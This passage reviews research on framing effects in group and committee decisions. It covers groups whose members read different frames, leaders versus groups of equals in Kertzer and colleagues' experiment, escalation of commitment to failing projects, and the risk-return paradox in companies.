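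Experienced people have the same difficulty. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar hiring task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three. Only a fifth of the groups chose the best candidate. Most chose the candidate the majority had preferred at the start, and they were satisfied with how they had decided. Two procedures meant to improve the discussion, assigning each member a candidate to argue for and listing pros and cons, did not improve the choice.

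Unlike the disease problem, these tasks are designed so that early opinions hurt the group's decision, because each member begins with a misleading part of the evidence. In other tasks, forming a view before discussion can help. Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, found that discussing estimates of quantities made people less accurate if they had not first made their own, because they considered too narrow a range of answers.

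The British Psychological Society's Research Digest describes experiments in which groups made worse hiring decisions if members began the meeting by announcing their preferences. Members then paid less attention to the information that followed. A sensible compromise would be for members to read the papers and write down their own estimates of costs and probabilities beforehand, but hold off on a preferred option until the group has gone through the evidence. Nobody has tested this on framed choices.

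Preparation is unlikely to help a group notice a frame if every member prepares from the same document. In both West Nile experiments, all three members of a group had read the same wording, so none came to the discussion with the other description in mind.

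## Groups whose members saw different frames

In *Group diversity and decision quality*, Yaniv (2011) compared groups whose members had all read the same frame with groups whose members had read different frames. Each participant first read a choice between a sure option and a risky option in one of two frames and privately stated a preference. Participants then considered the same problem, or a related one, as a group.

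Preferences became more extreme and the framing effect grew in the same-frame groups, while in the mixed groups preferences converged and the effect fell to zero. Yaniv was testing whether the advantage of groups over individuals depends on their composition, and judged decisions by how well they resisted framing. By that measure, meeting as a group made decisions worse unless the members had read different versions.

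Yaniv's finding that groups amplify the framing effect when all members see the same frame fits poorly with Neale and colleagues' idea that groups disregard the wording. But majority rule alone could produce this amplification, even if the discussion made no one more convinced.

### How a mixed group can show an effect of zero

The framing effect of zero is harder to interpret, because a mixed group doesn't belong to either frame. Suppose 100 groups each contain two readers of the gain frame and two readers of the loss frame, and 60 of the groups agree on the risky option. If a researcher credits each member with the group's choice, 60% of the readers of each frame count as having chosen the risky option. The framing effect is then zero, and it would be zero even if the groups had chosen at random.

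If the zero comes from the answers groups agreed on, it follows from the design. It is informative if it comes from answers members gave privately after the meeting, when they were free to return to their first choice. Organisations would learn more from how often mixed groups took the risk, and whether that depended on how many members had read each version.

Kerr and colleagues excluded two earlier experiments from their comparison of groups and individuals because group members had not all received the same potentially biasing information. Kameda and Davis (1990), in *The function of the reference point*, gave members of the same group different reference points. Tindale, Sheffey and Scott (1993), in *Framing and Group Decision-Making*, varied the proportion of group members who saw each frame and asked whether members' thinking changed along with their preferences. Neither design shows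 whether groups are more biased than individuals, but both are suited to studying how a group settles a disagreement created by the frames.

### Cancelled votes or a recognised equivalence

Mixed groups could lose the framing effect in at least two ways. Members might compare their versions, realise that both describe the same programmes and decide without relying on either wording. Or they might notice nothing, and the cautious members who read about gains might offset the bolder members who read about losses.

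These explanations lead to different predictions when more members of a group read one frame than the other. Based on the Many Labs results, the table below assumes that each reader of the gain frame has a 36% chance of favouring the risky option and each reader of the loss frame has a 64% chance. The middle column assumes that groups of five vote on their initial preferences. The last column assumes that a group needs only one reader of each frame to recognise that the frames are equivalent, and that groups which recognise this are equally likely to choose either option.

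| Members who read the loss frame | Groups choosing the risky option, votes only (%) | Groups choosing the risky option, with recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 34 | 50 |
| 2 | 44 | 50 |
| 3 | 56 | 50 |
| 4 | 66 | 50 |
| 5 | 75 | 75 |

If opposing votes cancel out, each additional reader of the loss frame makes the risky option more likely. If members recognise that the two frames describe the same options, the first person with a different version has most of the effect. Real groups would probably fall in between, because one person may notice the equivalence but fail to persuade the others.

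Groups split evenly between the two frames can't separate the two accounts, because both predict about 50%. The best comparison is between groups of five with one reader of the loss frame and groups of five with four, where voting predicts a gap of 32 points and full recognition predicts none. An experiment would need about 35 groups of each kind, or 350 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Comparing groups of three with one and two such readers would be much less efficient, because the predicted gap is only 15 points and detecting it would take about 340 groups in total, or 1,000 people.

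Another test compares four-person groups in which two members privately favour each option. In some groups everyone read the gain frame, and in others some members read the gain frame and some the loss frame. If only the members' initial preferences matter, both kinds of group should choose the risky option equally often. A difference would mean that mixing the frames affected the group's choice in some way beyond producing the initial disagreement.

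That difference could arise even if nobody worked out that the two versions matched. McGuire and colleagues suggested that an argument that seems self-evidently correct to readers of one frame may not seem so to readers of the other. Discussion could therefore weaken the frames' effect.

To check more directly whether members recognise that the two versions are equivalent, a researcher could record the discussion and note whether anyone restates an option in the other frame. Afterwards, members could say privately whether the versions described the same outcomes, then answer a new problem in a single frame. People who had learned to translate between descriptions might show a smaller framing effect on this problem, whereas people who had only been outvoted should be as susceptible as before. Baillon and colleagues' final round of private choices served a similar purpose. The experiment would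 also need people who read both versions alone, because some of the benefit may come from the second description rather than from the group.

No experiment on mixed groups appears to have combined these measurements. Yaniv reports that preferences converged, which both accounts predict. Tindale and colleagues asked about changes in thinking, which is more direct evidence about the mechanism, but members can change how they think about a problem without recognising that two descriptions are equivalent. Cancellation is the simpler explanation for now, because it needs only a majority vote and also explains the larger effect in same-frame groups.

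### Members with different recent experiences

Wording is only one source of a reference point. Two managers who read identical papers may still judge a proposal differently if one's division has just beaten its target and the other's has just missed it. Showing them both frames would not remove this difference, because it comes from their divisions' results.

*The Effect of Reference Point on Decisionmaking Under Risk* (He and Bai, 1997) reports a study of a situation of this kind with 300 people. Participants first experienced a gain, a loss or neither, then chose between bets that differed in risk, both alone and in groups of three that had to reach a consensus. When choosing alone, people who had recently lost or broken even preferred riskier bets than those who had recently gained.

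He and Bai found that majority rule mainly determined what the groups chose. Members who had lost did not have more influence than the others, although someone trying to recover a loss may argue harder than someone protecting a gain. The social setting did affect the members who had gained, so preferences were not equally steady across the group.

This is useful evidence for the cancellation account because members had no equivalence between frames to discover. Recent winners and recent losers had experienced different things, and their groups still settled the disagreement largely by how many members were on each side. The result doesn't prove that groups with differently worded papers do the same, but it shows that a mixture of reference points can produce a compromise without anyone recognising that two frames describe the same choice.

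Who sits on a committee may affect its decision as much as its briefing papers do. If two of three members have recently made gains, majority rule will tend to produce a cautious decision, and replacing one of those two with someone who has recently had losses could reverse it.

### Giving committee members both descriptions

Yaniv's experiment implies that a committee should see the same facts in both frames. An organisation could give one version to half the members and the other version to the rest, or give everyone a paper that contains both. Yaniv's result applies directly only to the first approach.

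Giving members different versions leaves each of them as susceptible to the frame as before and relies on the meeting to correct the imbalance. On a board of five, the most even split is three to two. Without discussion, a vote would favour the risky option 44% of the time if two members had the loss frame and 56% of the time if three did, so whoever distributes the papers could still tilt the decision slightly.

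A board of four can be split evenly between the two frames, but its votes will often tie. With the same shares, about 40% of such boards would start with two members on each side, compared with 32% of boards whose members had all read the gain frame. If the chair always broke ties in favour of the sure option, 30% of the mixed boards would take the risk, compared with 70% if the chair always favoured the risky option. Mixing the frames would reduce the influence of whoever wrote the board paper and increase the influence of the chair.

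Members also have to feel able to keep a different view long enough to explain it. Wright and Rowe (2011) conclude in their review, *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, that changes of opinion after deliberation are most likely to be appropriate when membership is mixed and the minority is protected from pressure to conform. They add that members must exchange information and be able to evaluate the reasons behind each other's advice. A board that votes by show of hands without first discussing the decision meets few of these conditions, even if its members have read different papers.

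Yaniv relates the findings to the Delphi method, in which people give judgements separately, see what the others think and then revise their own. The method could help distinguish between the two explanations as well as protect dissenters. If members of a mixed panel converge after seeing only each other's votes, they did not need to compare the descriptions to do so, but if they converge only after seeing each other's reasons, the content of those reasons probably matters.

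Giving everyone both descriptions is simpler and fairer, since all the members work from the same document. It also removes the author's choice of frame, which matters because people can use framing deliberately. Grüne-Yanoff (2016) discusses some policy proposals meant to reduce framing effects and others meant to use them to influence decisions. A rule that every document must state both the gains and the losses is an example of a proposal to reduce them.

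The paper has to describe both options in the same way. Suppose a company must choose between two restructuring plans that affect 600 jobs. A balanced paper would say that 200 jobs stay and 400 go under the cautious plan, and that the risky plan has a one-third chance that all 600 stay and none go, and a two-thirds chance that none stay and all 600 go. If the paper described the cautious plan in full but mentioned only the chance of saving all 600 jobs under the risky plan, DeKay and Dou's scoring would predict a tilt towards the risky plan as large as the one in the classic loss frame.

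Studies of individuals give some reason to expect that a committee paper presenting both frames would reduce the framing effect, but not eliminate it. When McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions in turn, the frame mattered less than usual, but those people answered twice, whereas a committee decides once. Complete descriptions in the language of a single frame still leave about half the effect, so the paper should give both the number of jobs kept and the number lost.

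No experiment seems to have tested a two-sided paper as a procedure for working committees. Such a test would have to avoid the problem with Yaniv's zero framing effect. If every committee receives the same paper, there are no longer two frames to compare, so the effect disappears by definition. Researchers would have to vary which description comes first and check whether the order changes the decision. They would also need committees that received only one frame, and individuals who read the two-sided paper alone. If the order affected those individuals as little as it affected the committees, the paper would explain the resistance rather than the meeting.

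Even without that test, the two-sided paper is worth using for important decisions. It adds only a few sentences, and members who disagree about the choice will at least be arguing about the same consequences. Giving members different versions is harder to recommend outside an experiment, since they may distrust a process that does this without telling them.

### Different frames and different people

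The group diversity in Yaniv's title refers to differences in what participants had read. Kerr and colleagues point out that "homogeneous" often describes groups whose members have similar personalities or demographic traits. For studies of bias, they define a homogeneous group as one whose members have all received the same information, though members may still differ in what they notice and remember. By this definition, three accountants who read differently framed versions of a paper are not a homogeneous group.

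The experiment therefore does not directly support recruiting a more varied board to counter framing effects. A separate experiment, described in the next section, found no effect of demographic and political diversity. People from different departments may still bring different reference points, as He and Bai's winners and losers did, but an organisation would need to check this rather than infer it from their job titles.

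Group members can also differ in their ideas. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* reports that small groups can overcome intuitive biases through dialogue, and that more cognitively diverse groups tend to deliberate more successfully. The study looked at the solutions groups discussed and how many ideas they started with. Starting with more ideas could help because the right answer is more likely to be among them. But the disease problem has no demonstrably right choice, so a wider range of opinions may help a group notice the frame without bringing it closer to agreement.

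## Groups with a leader and groups of equals

Most experiments on framing in groups were too small to show whether the framing effect shrinks or grows in groups. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), political scientists interested in foreign policy, ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*. Prospect theory is a popular explanation of why governments gamble when they are losing, but critics object that it describes individuals, while groups make many of the decisions. If group discussion removed individuals' biases, the theory would explain little about what states do.

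Participants decided alone or in online chat rooms of up to five people. In some rooms, the members were equals trying to reach a joint decision. In others, the researchers picked a leader at random, who made the choice after hearing from the other members as advisers. The framing task was a version of the disease problem set in a war zone. Participants chose between responses to an epidemic, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost.

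| | People | Decisions | Average group size | Margin of error, framing effect | Margin of error, difference from individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 760 | 760 | – | ±7 points | – |
| Groups with a leader | 1,555 | 365 | 4.3 | ±10 points | ±12 points |
| Groups of equals | 1,658 | 406 | 4.1 | ±9 points | ±12 points |

The counts come from *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the data. The margins are rough 95% figures that assume half the decisions fell in each frame and people answered as they did in Many Labs. On those assumptions, if groups halve the effect, the study had about a two-in-three chance of detecting this with either kind of group alone, and about an 80% chance with both kinds together.

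Deciding in a group did not reduce the framing effect. Groups with a leader showed a larger effect than individuals. For groups of equals, the answer depended on how the researchers converted the members' answers into a group decision. The effect was larger than in individuals when they looked at unanimous decisions (p below 0.005), but not clearly different when they took the majority's choice or the median member's. (With only two options, the majority and the median member can disagree only when a group is tied.)

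### What a random leader adds

The result for groups with a leader is more interesting because counting votes can't explain it. A randomly chosen leader who ignored the advisers would choose as any other individual does, so something about the meeting or the role must have changed what leaders chose.

The simplest possibility is that leaders gave some weight to how many group members favoured each option. Suppose individuals show a 28-point framing effect. In groups of five, a leader who always sided with the majority would show a 50-point effect, the same as a majority vote. A leader who sided with the majority half the time and otherwise followed their own view would show a 39-point effect. The effect would therefore grow even if discussion made the frame no more convincing to anyone.

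Being responsible for others could also have changed the leaders' choices, since up to four people were watching and observers penalise caution in the loss frame. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a third kind of group, in which the leader decides in front of the others but doesn't hear their views.

The study compared each kind of group with individuals, so it does not show that leaders make framing effects worse than equal votes do. A comparison between the two kinds of group would have a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. Zhu and colleagues point out that this comparison needs its own test.

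Some advisers still disagreed with each other or with the leader after discussion. Zhu and colleagues report an average variance of 0.142 in the final choices within these groups. If they coded the two options as 0 and 1, two members picked at random from the same group disagreed between 28% and 37% of the time, depending on which variance formula they used. Two strangers answering like the Many Labs participants would disagree 46% of the time. So discussion probably brought members closer together, but many leaders still decided while at least one member preferred the other option.

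### Groups that reached unanimity

With samples of this size, the p-value for unanimous groups implies that the framing effect was at least about 15 points larger in those groups than in individuals. This difference is weak evidence that agreeing on a decision makes people more susceptible to framing, because unanimous groups are not a random sample of groups. A group that starts four to one will usually find it easier to agree than one that starts three to two, and the larger side is usually the one the frame favours.

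The table shows how much this selection could matter in groups of five, again using the Many Labs shares. The first row assumes that discussion has no effect except to persuade a lone dissenter to join the other four, and the second assumes that it has no effect.

| Groups that end up unanimous | Share of all groups (%) | Unanimous groups choosing the risky option, gain and loss frame (%) | Framing effect among unanimous groups | Framing effect among all groups, if the rest take the sure option |
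|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one dissenter at the start | 47 | 13, 87 | 75 points | 35 points |
| No dissenter at the start | 11 | 5, 95 | 89 points | 10 points |

In the second row, the unanimous groups show an effect three times that of individuals, even though nobody has changed their mind. The last column gives the effect if unanimity is the rule for a real committee, which needs a default when its members can't agree. If the default is the sure option, the effect is 35 points in one case and 10 in the other. Looking only at the groups that agreed would make a unanimity rule seem dangerous when it may protect an organisation from the frame.

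A second problem arises when people lean towards the same option in both frames, as the Japanese interviewees did. If group members chose each option in the same proportions as those interviewees, 54% of gain-frame groups would start with at most one dissenter, but only 38% of loss-frame groups would. Comparing only unanimous groups would then compare a majority of the gain-frame groups with a minority of the loss-frame groups. Random assignment makes the full sets of groups comparable, but not the subsets that happened to agree.

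The way members recorded their answers adds some uncertainty. According to Zhu and colleagues, people in groups of equals reported the group's position if they believed the group was unanimous, so someone who had quietly gone along with the others counted as agreeing.

A better analysis would keep every group and report, for each frame, how many agreed on the sure option, agreed on the risky option or did not agree. The majority and median results are closer to this and should be given more weight than the unanimous result.

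### Why majority decisions showed no clear increase

It is a little surprising that majority decisions did not clearly differ from individual ones. If individuals had shown a 28-point framing effect, voting alone should have raised it to about 41 points in groups of three or four (with ties settled by a coin toss) and higher in groups of five. The study had a reasonable chance of detecting an increase of that size.

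The wording may have had less influence on these participants. An effect of 15 points among individuals would grow to only about 22 in groups of four, and 406 groups are too few to detect that difference. Or most participants may have favoured the same option in both frames, which would limit how much voting could strengthen the effect. Most interestingly, discussion may have weakened the frame's influence while voting strengthened it, so that the two roughly cancelled out. Neale and colleagues could then be right that groups pay less attention to the wording, even though it affects group decisions no less than individual ones.

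Kertzer and colleagues published their dataset, so anyone could check this by simulating votes among the 760 people who decided alone, as Baillon and colleagues did for gambles. If the simulated groups showed a clearly larger framing effect than the real ones, discussion would have helped.

### Leader traits, diversity and group size

Even when an organisation can't choose whether a group decides, it can choose the group's members. Kertzer and colleagues compared groups on four kinds of diversity and found that diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Disagreement is a problem if a committee has to act, and it also means that any analysis of unanimous decisions will underrepresent diverse groups.

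These comparisons are much less precise than the main one. When all 771 groups are split into a more diverse and a less diverse half, the difference between the halves' framing effects has a margin of error of about 14 points. The result is therefore evidence against diversity removing the framing effect, but diversity could still reduce it by a third.

The same problem is worse for tests of leader traits, because there were only 365 leaders. If half of them had some trait, such as experience of managing people, the framing effect would have to differ by about 28 points between the halves for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would require one half to show a typical framing effect and the other to show none.

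Zhu and colleagues tested whether demographic, attitudinal or personality traits made people who decided alone more or less susceptible to framing. They examined 108 combinations of a trait and one of the study's three tasks. Six were statistically significant in the human data, and chance alone would produce five or six. With 760 people, the study could have missed moderate differences, but its result agrees with Kühberger's finding that personal characteristics predict little. Companies therefore have no good evidence about what sort of person to appoint as chair to avoid framing effects.

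A null result for group size would also mean little. The groups had at most five members and averaged just over four. Under majority rule, the model predicts a framing effect 9 points larger in groups of five than in groups of three, and detecting that difference would take roughly 3,000 groups.

The effect of participation is even harder to study, because researchers can't randomly assign how much members take part in a free discussion. A group may talk more because its members are conscientious or because they disagree, and either could be related to its choice. So even if talkative groups were less affected by the frame, making a quiet committee talk longer might not help.

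### Framing compared with the other two biases

The same study tested two other tendencies that may make foreign policy more aggressive. Intentionality bias is the tendency to see an event as more deliberate the more harm it does. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Neither kind of group significantly reduced either tendency.

Framing was the most consistent of the three biases. In Zhu and colleagues' reanalysis, the loss frame increased risk-taking among individuals, groups with a leader and groups of equals. Reactive devaluation was not significant even among individuals, so there was no clear bias for groups to reduce. The summary that groups are "just as susceptible as individuals" is therefore less informative about reactive devaluation than about framing.

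In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* (2022), published after the invasion of Ukraine, Kertzer said that group deliberation was unlikely to reduce the kind of risk-taking Vladimir Putin might turn to after early setbacks. He said the tendency to take risks when facing losses may even grow in groups.

The first of these claims follows fairly directly from the results. A larger framing effect is not enough to support the second, because it could also come from groups being more cautious about gains. For a government that is already losing, the relevant comparison is how often groups and individuals took the risk in the loss frame. The risky option in this task was also a gamble on saving lives in an epidemic, so choosing it was not in itself aggressive.

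### Anonymous citizens in a chat room

Kertzer and colleagues acknowledge that their groups differed from a cabinet or a board. The members were ordinary citizens who took part anonymously, did not know one another and communicated by typing, and their decisions had no consequences.

Typing is the least worrying of these differences. The only earlier sign that it mattered came from McGuire and colleagues' computer groups in 1987. Here hundreds of groups typed and still showed a framing effect, so the 1987 result was probably due to the small number of groups or the particular budgeting problems they were given.

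Using ordinary citizens as subjects is also less of a problem than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments given to both political elites and members of the public, and found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Those comparisons were between individuals, though, so they don't show that officials behave like citizens when deciding with colleagues whose careers and departments are at stake.

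Real stakes may matter less than the amount of information people have. In Kühberger's experiment, real stakes made little difference to individuals once the sums were large. But in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated several political experiments with shorter and longer scenarios and found that adding context weakened the treatment effects. A cabinet paper contains far more context than a few sentences about an epidemic, so the framing effect could be smaller in real committees than in these chat rooms. It would probably also be smaller for a real official deciding alone, however, so the comparison between groups and individuals would not change.

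The evidence is thinnest on the last factor, the members' anonymity. Strangers in a chat room have no reputation to protect and will never meet again. People who work together may defer more to a leader who controls their promotion, or may be more willing to object because they trust each other. In Milch and colleagues' study, existing teams showed about the same framing effect as individuals, but there were only 34 teams and none had a formal leader.

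Records of real meetings do at least confirm that advisers influence leaders. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents chose conflict more often when advisers who favoured force dominated the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own leanings. A frame that shifts most of the advisers in the same direction may therefore influence a leader who never saw the framed information.

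### Later experiments

No later experiment of comparable size appears to have tested framing in human groups. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included some of the same researchers, comes closest but studied a different judgement. Individuals and groups assessed how determined an adversary was, then received new information. Groups started with higher assessments than individuals and changed them less. No one has tested whether the same holds for framing. If it does, a committee that has already discussed a proposal as a loss may respond less than an individual would when someone later restates it as a gain. That would be a reason to put both descriptions in the committee's paper from the start instead of relying on a correction at the meeting.

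Zhu and colleagues' own experiment replaced the human participants with copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, each given a profile from the original survey. The loss frame increased risky choices in the simulated groups too, both with and without a leader. This is not a replication, since no new people took part and the model was very likely trained on many accounts of the disease problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest using such simulations to decide which experiments are worth running on people. The most useful one would repeat the comparison between leaders and individuals, with enough groups to show whether leaders follow their advisers or respond to the role itself.

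## Risk taking when a project or company is below target

In the experiments described so far, a few words usually determined whether people saw a gain or a loss, but in a company the loss often exists before anyone describes the choice, because a project is over budget or profits have missed their target. Management researchers have used prospect theory to explain why people keep funding failing projects and why struggling companies seem to take more risks than successful ones. *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues* (Bromiley and Rau, 2022) cites a review that found over 500 articles using the theory in leading management journals. The explanation works fairly well for failing projects, but for whole companies it depends on assumptions that few of those articles state.

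### Why people keep funding a failing project

Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more resources into a failing course of action. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) lists three defining features: someone has invested money, time or effort in a goal, has learned that the investment isn't working, and can either invest more or withdraw. What they have already spent is a sunk cost, which they can't recover whatever they decide.

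In 1986, the management researcher Glen Whyte used prospect theory to explain why people continue failing projects. If they still judge a project from where they stood before it began, stopping means accepting a sure loss, while continuing offers a chance of breaking even.

Suppose a company has spent $5 million on a product. Finishing it would cost another $5 million, and the product would then have a 40% chance of earning $10 million and a 60% chance of earning nothing. The next $5 million would bring in $4 million on average, so the company should stop. The table shows the decision evaluated from two reference points, using the 1992 formulas and median estimates.

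| Reference point | Stop | Continue | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first $5 million | Lose $5 million for certain (−9.3) | 40% chance of breaking even, 60% chance of losing $10 million (−8.8) | Continue |
| Today | No change (0) | 40% chance of gaining $5 million, 60% chance of losing $5 million (−3.3) | Stop |

The decision depends on whether the managers have written off the first $5 million. Kahneman and Tversky made a similar observation in 1979 about a gambler who "has not made peace with his losses". As in the disease problem, λ cancels in the first row because neither option can end in a gain, so loss aversion doesn't explain why the company continues. Once the managers measure gains and losses from today, loss aversion is a further reason to stop.

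Continuing a project that has gone badly is sometimes the right choice. If finishing the product cost only another $1 million, the same 40% chance of $10 million would make it a good investment. Managers also often receive ambiguous news. *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour* (Rice, 2010), a critical history of this research, describes Bowen's 1987 argument that some apparent cases of escalation are dilemmas rather than errors, because the decision maker couldn't tell that the project was failing. An experiment can show that people continued for a bad reason only if it makes the odds clear to them.

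### Self-justification

Barry Staw, who began the research on escalation in the 1970s, argued instead that people reinvest to justify their original decision, to themselves or to others. His explanation and prospect theory make different predictions about someone who inherits a failing project. This person has no earlier decision to defend, so self-justification gives them little reason to continue. Prospect theory predicts that they may still continue if they treat the money already spent as a loss to recover.

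Whyte concluded that escalation does not require personal responsibility. One of Whyte's examples was President Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the Vietnam War although earlier presidents had begun American involvement. Rice objects that politicians often take office promising to fix an inherited problem, and that a new leader becomes responsible after the first reinvestment. So a historical case like this can't easily show whether escalation depends on personal responsibility.

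Experiments can separate the effect of responsibility for an earlier decision from the effect of framing, but many early ones varied both at once. If the description given to the people responsible for the first decision also makes the losses more prominent, either responsibility or framing could explain a difference in their choices. Morgan and Hansen (2006), in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, removed the differences in framing between their conditions and found that prospect theory predicted escalation better than self-justification did. They limit this conclusion to the setting they tested.

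In *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing*, Rutledge varied whether groups were responsible for an earlier investment and how information was framed. Groups escalated their commitment when they were responsible, which fits self-justification. According to Rice, a positive frame reduced this tendency, and a negative frame could lead even groups that were not responsible to escalate. These results suggest that either responsibility or framing can cause escalation, even when the other is removed.

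*Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) tested the common advice to give a failing project to a new manager. In three experiments, a second decision maker who was made to feel psychologically connected to the first escalated the first person's commitment. They may have wanted to justify the first person's choice, or they may have adopted that person's reference point. Either way, a successor from the same team is a doubtful safeguard, and an outsider who never thought of the money as theirs is probably a better one.

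Self-justification may also be stronger in some countries than in others. Rice describes a comparison by Greer and Stephens in which Mexican decision makers escalated more readily than American ones, but the Americans made much larger additional investments when they were personally responsible for the failing decision.

Most of this evidence comes from imagined projects. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, a 2023 study, notes that almost no experiments on responsibility have had real consequences for the participants. People who face no consequences have little reason to defend a decision that a questionnaire assigned to them, so these experiments could understate self-justification. They could also understate the pain of writing off real money.

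### Sunk costs in groups

Whyte expected groups to escalate more often than individuals, and by larger amounts. If most members lean towards continuing, discussion should strengthen that leaning, and the minority may go along to avoid conflict. Whyte's 1993 experiment supported this prediction. Kerr and colleagues found no other study comparing individuals and groups on sunk costs when they reviewed the research in 1996, and they classified Whyte's result as groups amplifying individual bias.

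Majority voting could produce this result even if no member changes their mind. Suppose 70% of individuals would continue a project after spending money on it, but only 30% would start the same project. If groups of five voted on their members' initial preferences, 84% of groups would continue and 16% would start. The sunk cost effect would grow from 40 percentage points to 67. If only 40% of individuals would continue after the spending, voting would reduce the figure to 32%, so a group would be more likely than an individual to stop.

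Voting is a less convincing explanation when groups decide how much to spend. In *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups*, a 2001 experiment, individuals and groups of three made a series of funding decisions based on a business case that Staw had used in 1976. Groups put more money into the failing course of action than individuals did, but only after repeated decisions. A group that simply settled on its middle member's figure wouldn't normally spend more than individuals do on average. The delay also suggests that the effect built up over the rounds, perhaps because members became more committed each time they defended the previous decision to one another, or because they gave more weight to a growing loss.

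Rice describes a 2003 conference paper in which Nowakowski and colleagues argued that groups respond mainly to how close a project is to completion, rather than to sunk costs. Spending and completion rise together in most projects, so their effects are easy to confuse. An experiment can separate them by including a project that has used 90% of its budget but is only 10% complete. Rice thinks both can influence a group at once. *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations*, by Smith, Tindale and Steiner, provides some support for this, since its groups, like individuals, took past losses into account. A nearly finished project usually costs less to complete, which is a legitimate reason to continue, whereas the amount already spent is not.

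Researchers also disagree about what shared responsibility does. Whyte argued that people in a group feel less to blame for the first decision, so they have less need to justify it and should be more willing to stop. Bazerman and colleagues argued in 1984 that the same lack of blame makes people more willing to gamble. Both effects could be real, because the first concerns blame for a decision that has already failed and the second concerns blame for the next one. A company could try to reduce the need to justify the original decision without encouraging gambling by having a committee approve a project and making a named person answerable for each later payment.

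*The Impact of Group Dynamics on Escalating Commitment*, a 2025 conference paper, reports three experiments on team size and gender. Members of larger teams felt less psychologically committed to the project, as we would expect from Whyte's argument about blame. This doesn't establish that larger teams are better at stopping projects, because a team can continue to fund a project that none of its members feels strongly about. Gender also affected how likely people thought the project was to succeed and how they funded it.

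### Framed strategy problems for managers

In most experiments on escalation, people are told that a project is failing. Other experiments keep the facts of a strategic decision the same and vary only how they are described. In 1999 the organisational psychologist Gerard Hodgkinson and colleagues gave such decisions to management students and then to senior managers at a bank. Each person also drew a map of the causes and effects, either before or after choosing. The frame influenced people who chose first, but not those who drew the map first.

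The result is encouraging because the senior managers, despite their experience, did show a framing effect when they chose without the map. It is less clear that the map itself removed the effect, because anyone who draws one has to spend longer on the problem, and enforced deliberation tends to reduce framing effects in individuals anyway. George Wright and Paul Goodwin made a similar objection in 2002, when they reported that an instruction to think harder could remove the effect among people with management experience. The experiment with managers also had only a few dozen people across four conditions, so those who used the map may still have shown a framing effect that was too small to detect.

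Even elaborate experimental scenarios are simpler than most decisions managers face. Bromiley and Rau point out that company proposals often present a single expected outcome rather than a list of possible results and their probabilities. Options appear, change and disappear while people are still deciding. James March and Zur Shapira found in 1987 that even when managers have figures, they rarely accept them as given. March and Shapira also found that managers use "risk" to mean something that could go badly, whereas in prospect theory a risky option can have good and bad outcomes.

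Bromiley and Rau cite a 2015 study by Steinhardt and Shapiro in which presenting a choice as a story, rather than as a bare pair of gambles, changed which option most people chose. Board proposals usually tell a story about the company and its market, so the classic problems may be a poor guide to the size or even the direction of a proposal's effect.

How a group understands its task may also affect its decision. In a 1970 study, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Kogan distinguished between groups that see themselves as estimating the chance of success and those that see themselves as choosing an acceptable level of risk. Estimating the chance tends to produce pessimistic arguments, while choosing an acceptable risk gives people more arguments for boldness. A chair could therefore influence a decision by asking "How likely is this to work?" instead of "What odds would we accept?", without changing how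 the options are described.

### Companies with low and variable returns

In 1980 the management scholar Edward Bowman reported that, within most industries, companies with lower average returns also had more variable returns. This became known as the risk-return paradox, because economists expect people to demand a higher return for taking more risk. Bowman suggested that troubled companies might be seeking risk, as people do when they face losses, according to prospect theory.

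Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas developed this idea in 1988. They drew a "close analogy" between a person's reference point and a company's target return, and separated companies above the target from those below it. Among companies below the target, those with lower returns had more variable returns, while among companies above it, those with higher returns did. They saw this as the pattern prospect theory predicts, in which companies seek risk below the target and accept it above the target only in exchange for a higher return.

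Companies with lower average returns are well known to have more variable returns, but this pattern can arise without anyone reacting to a target. Researchers usually calculate a company's average return and its variability from the same few years of profits, which can link the two by arithmetic alone. For example, suppose identical companies each earn 12% in a normal year and lose 8% in a year with a serious accident. Over five years, a company unlucky enough to have one accident will have a lower average return and more variable returns than a company that has none, even though both took the same risk.

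| Years with an accident | Average return (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| One | 8 | 8 |
| Two | 4 | 9.8 |

Every company followed the same strategy and took the same risks, yet the companies with the lowest returns have the most variable returns, as in Bowman's data.

Splitting the sample at a target can create the rest of the pattern, again without any company changing its behaviour because of the target. Suppose every company has the same expected return of 10%, but some are in steady businesses and others in volatile ones. After several years, the steady companies have averages of 9% or 11% and the volatile ones have averages of 5% or 15%. The volatile companies therefore have the lower returns among companies below 10% and the higher returns among those above it, which is the result Fiegenbaum and Thomas reported.

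The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Low returns may lead a company to take risks, but earlier risks that turned out badly may have lowered its returns. Weak management could also cause both, if the same managers who waste money fail to prevent unexpected problems.

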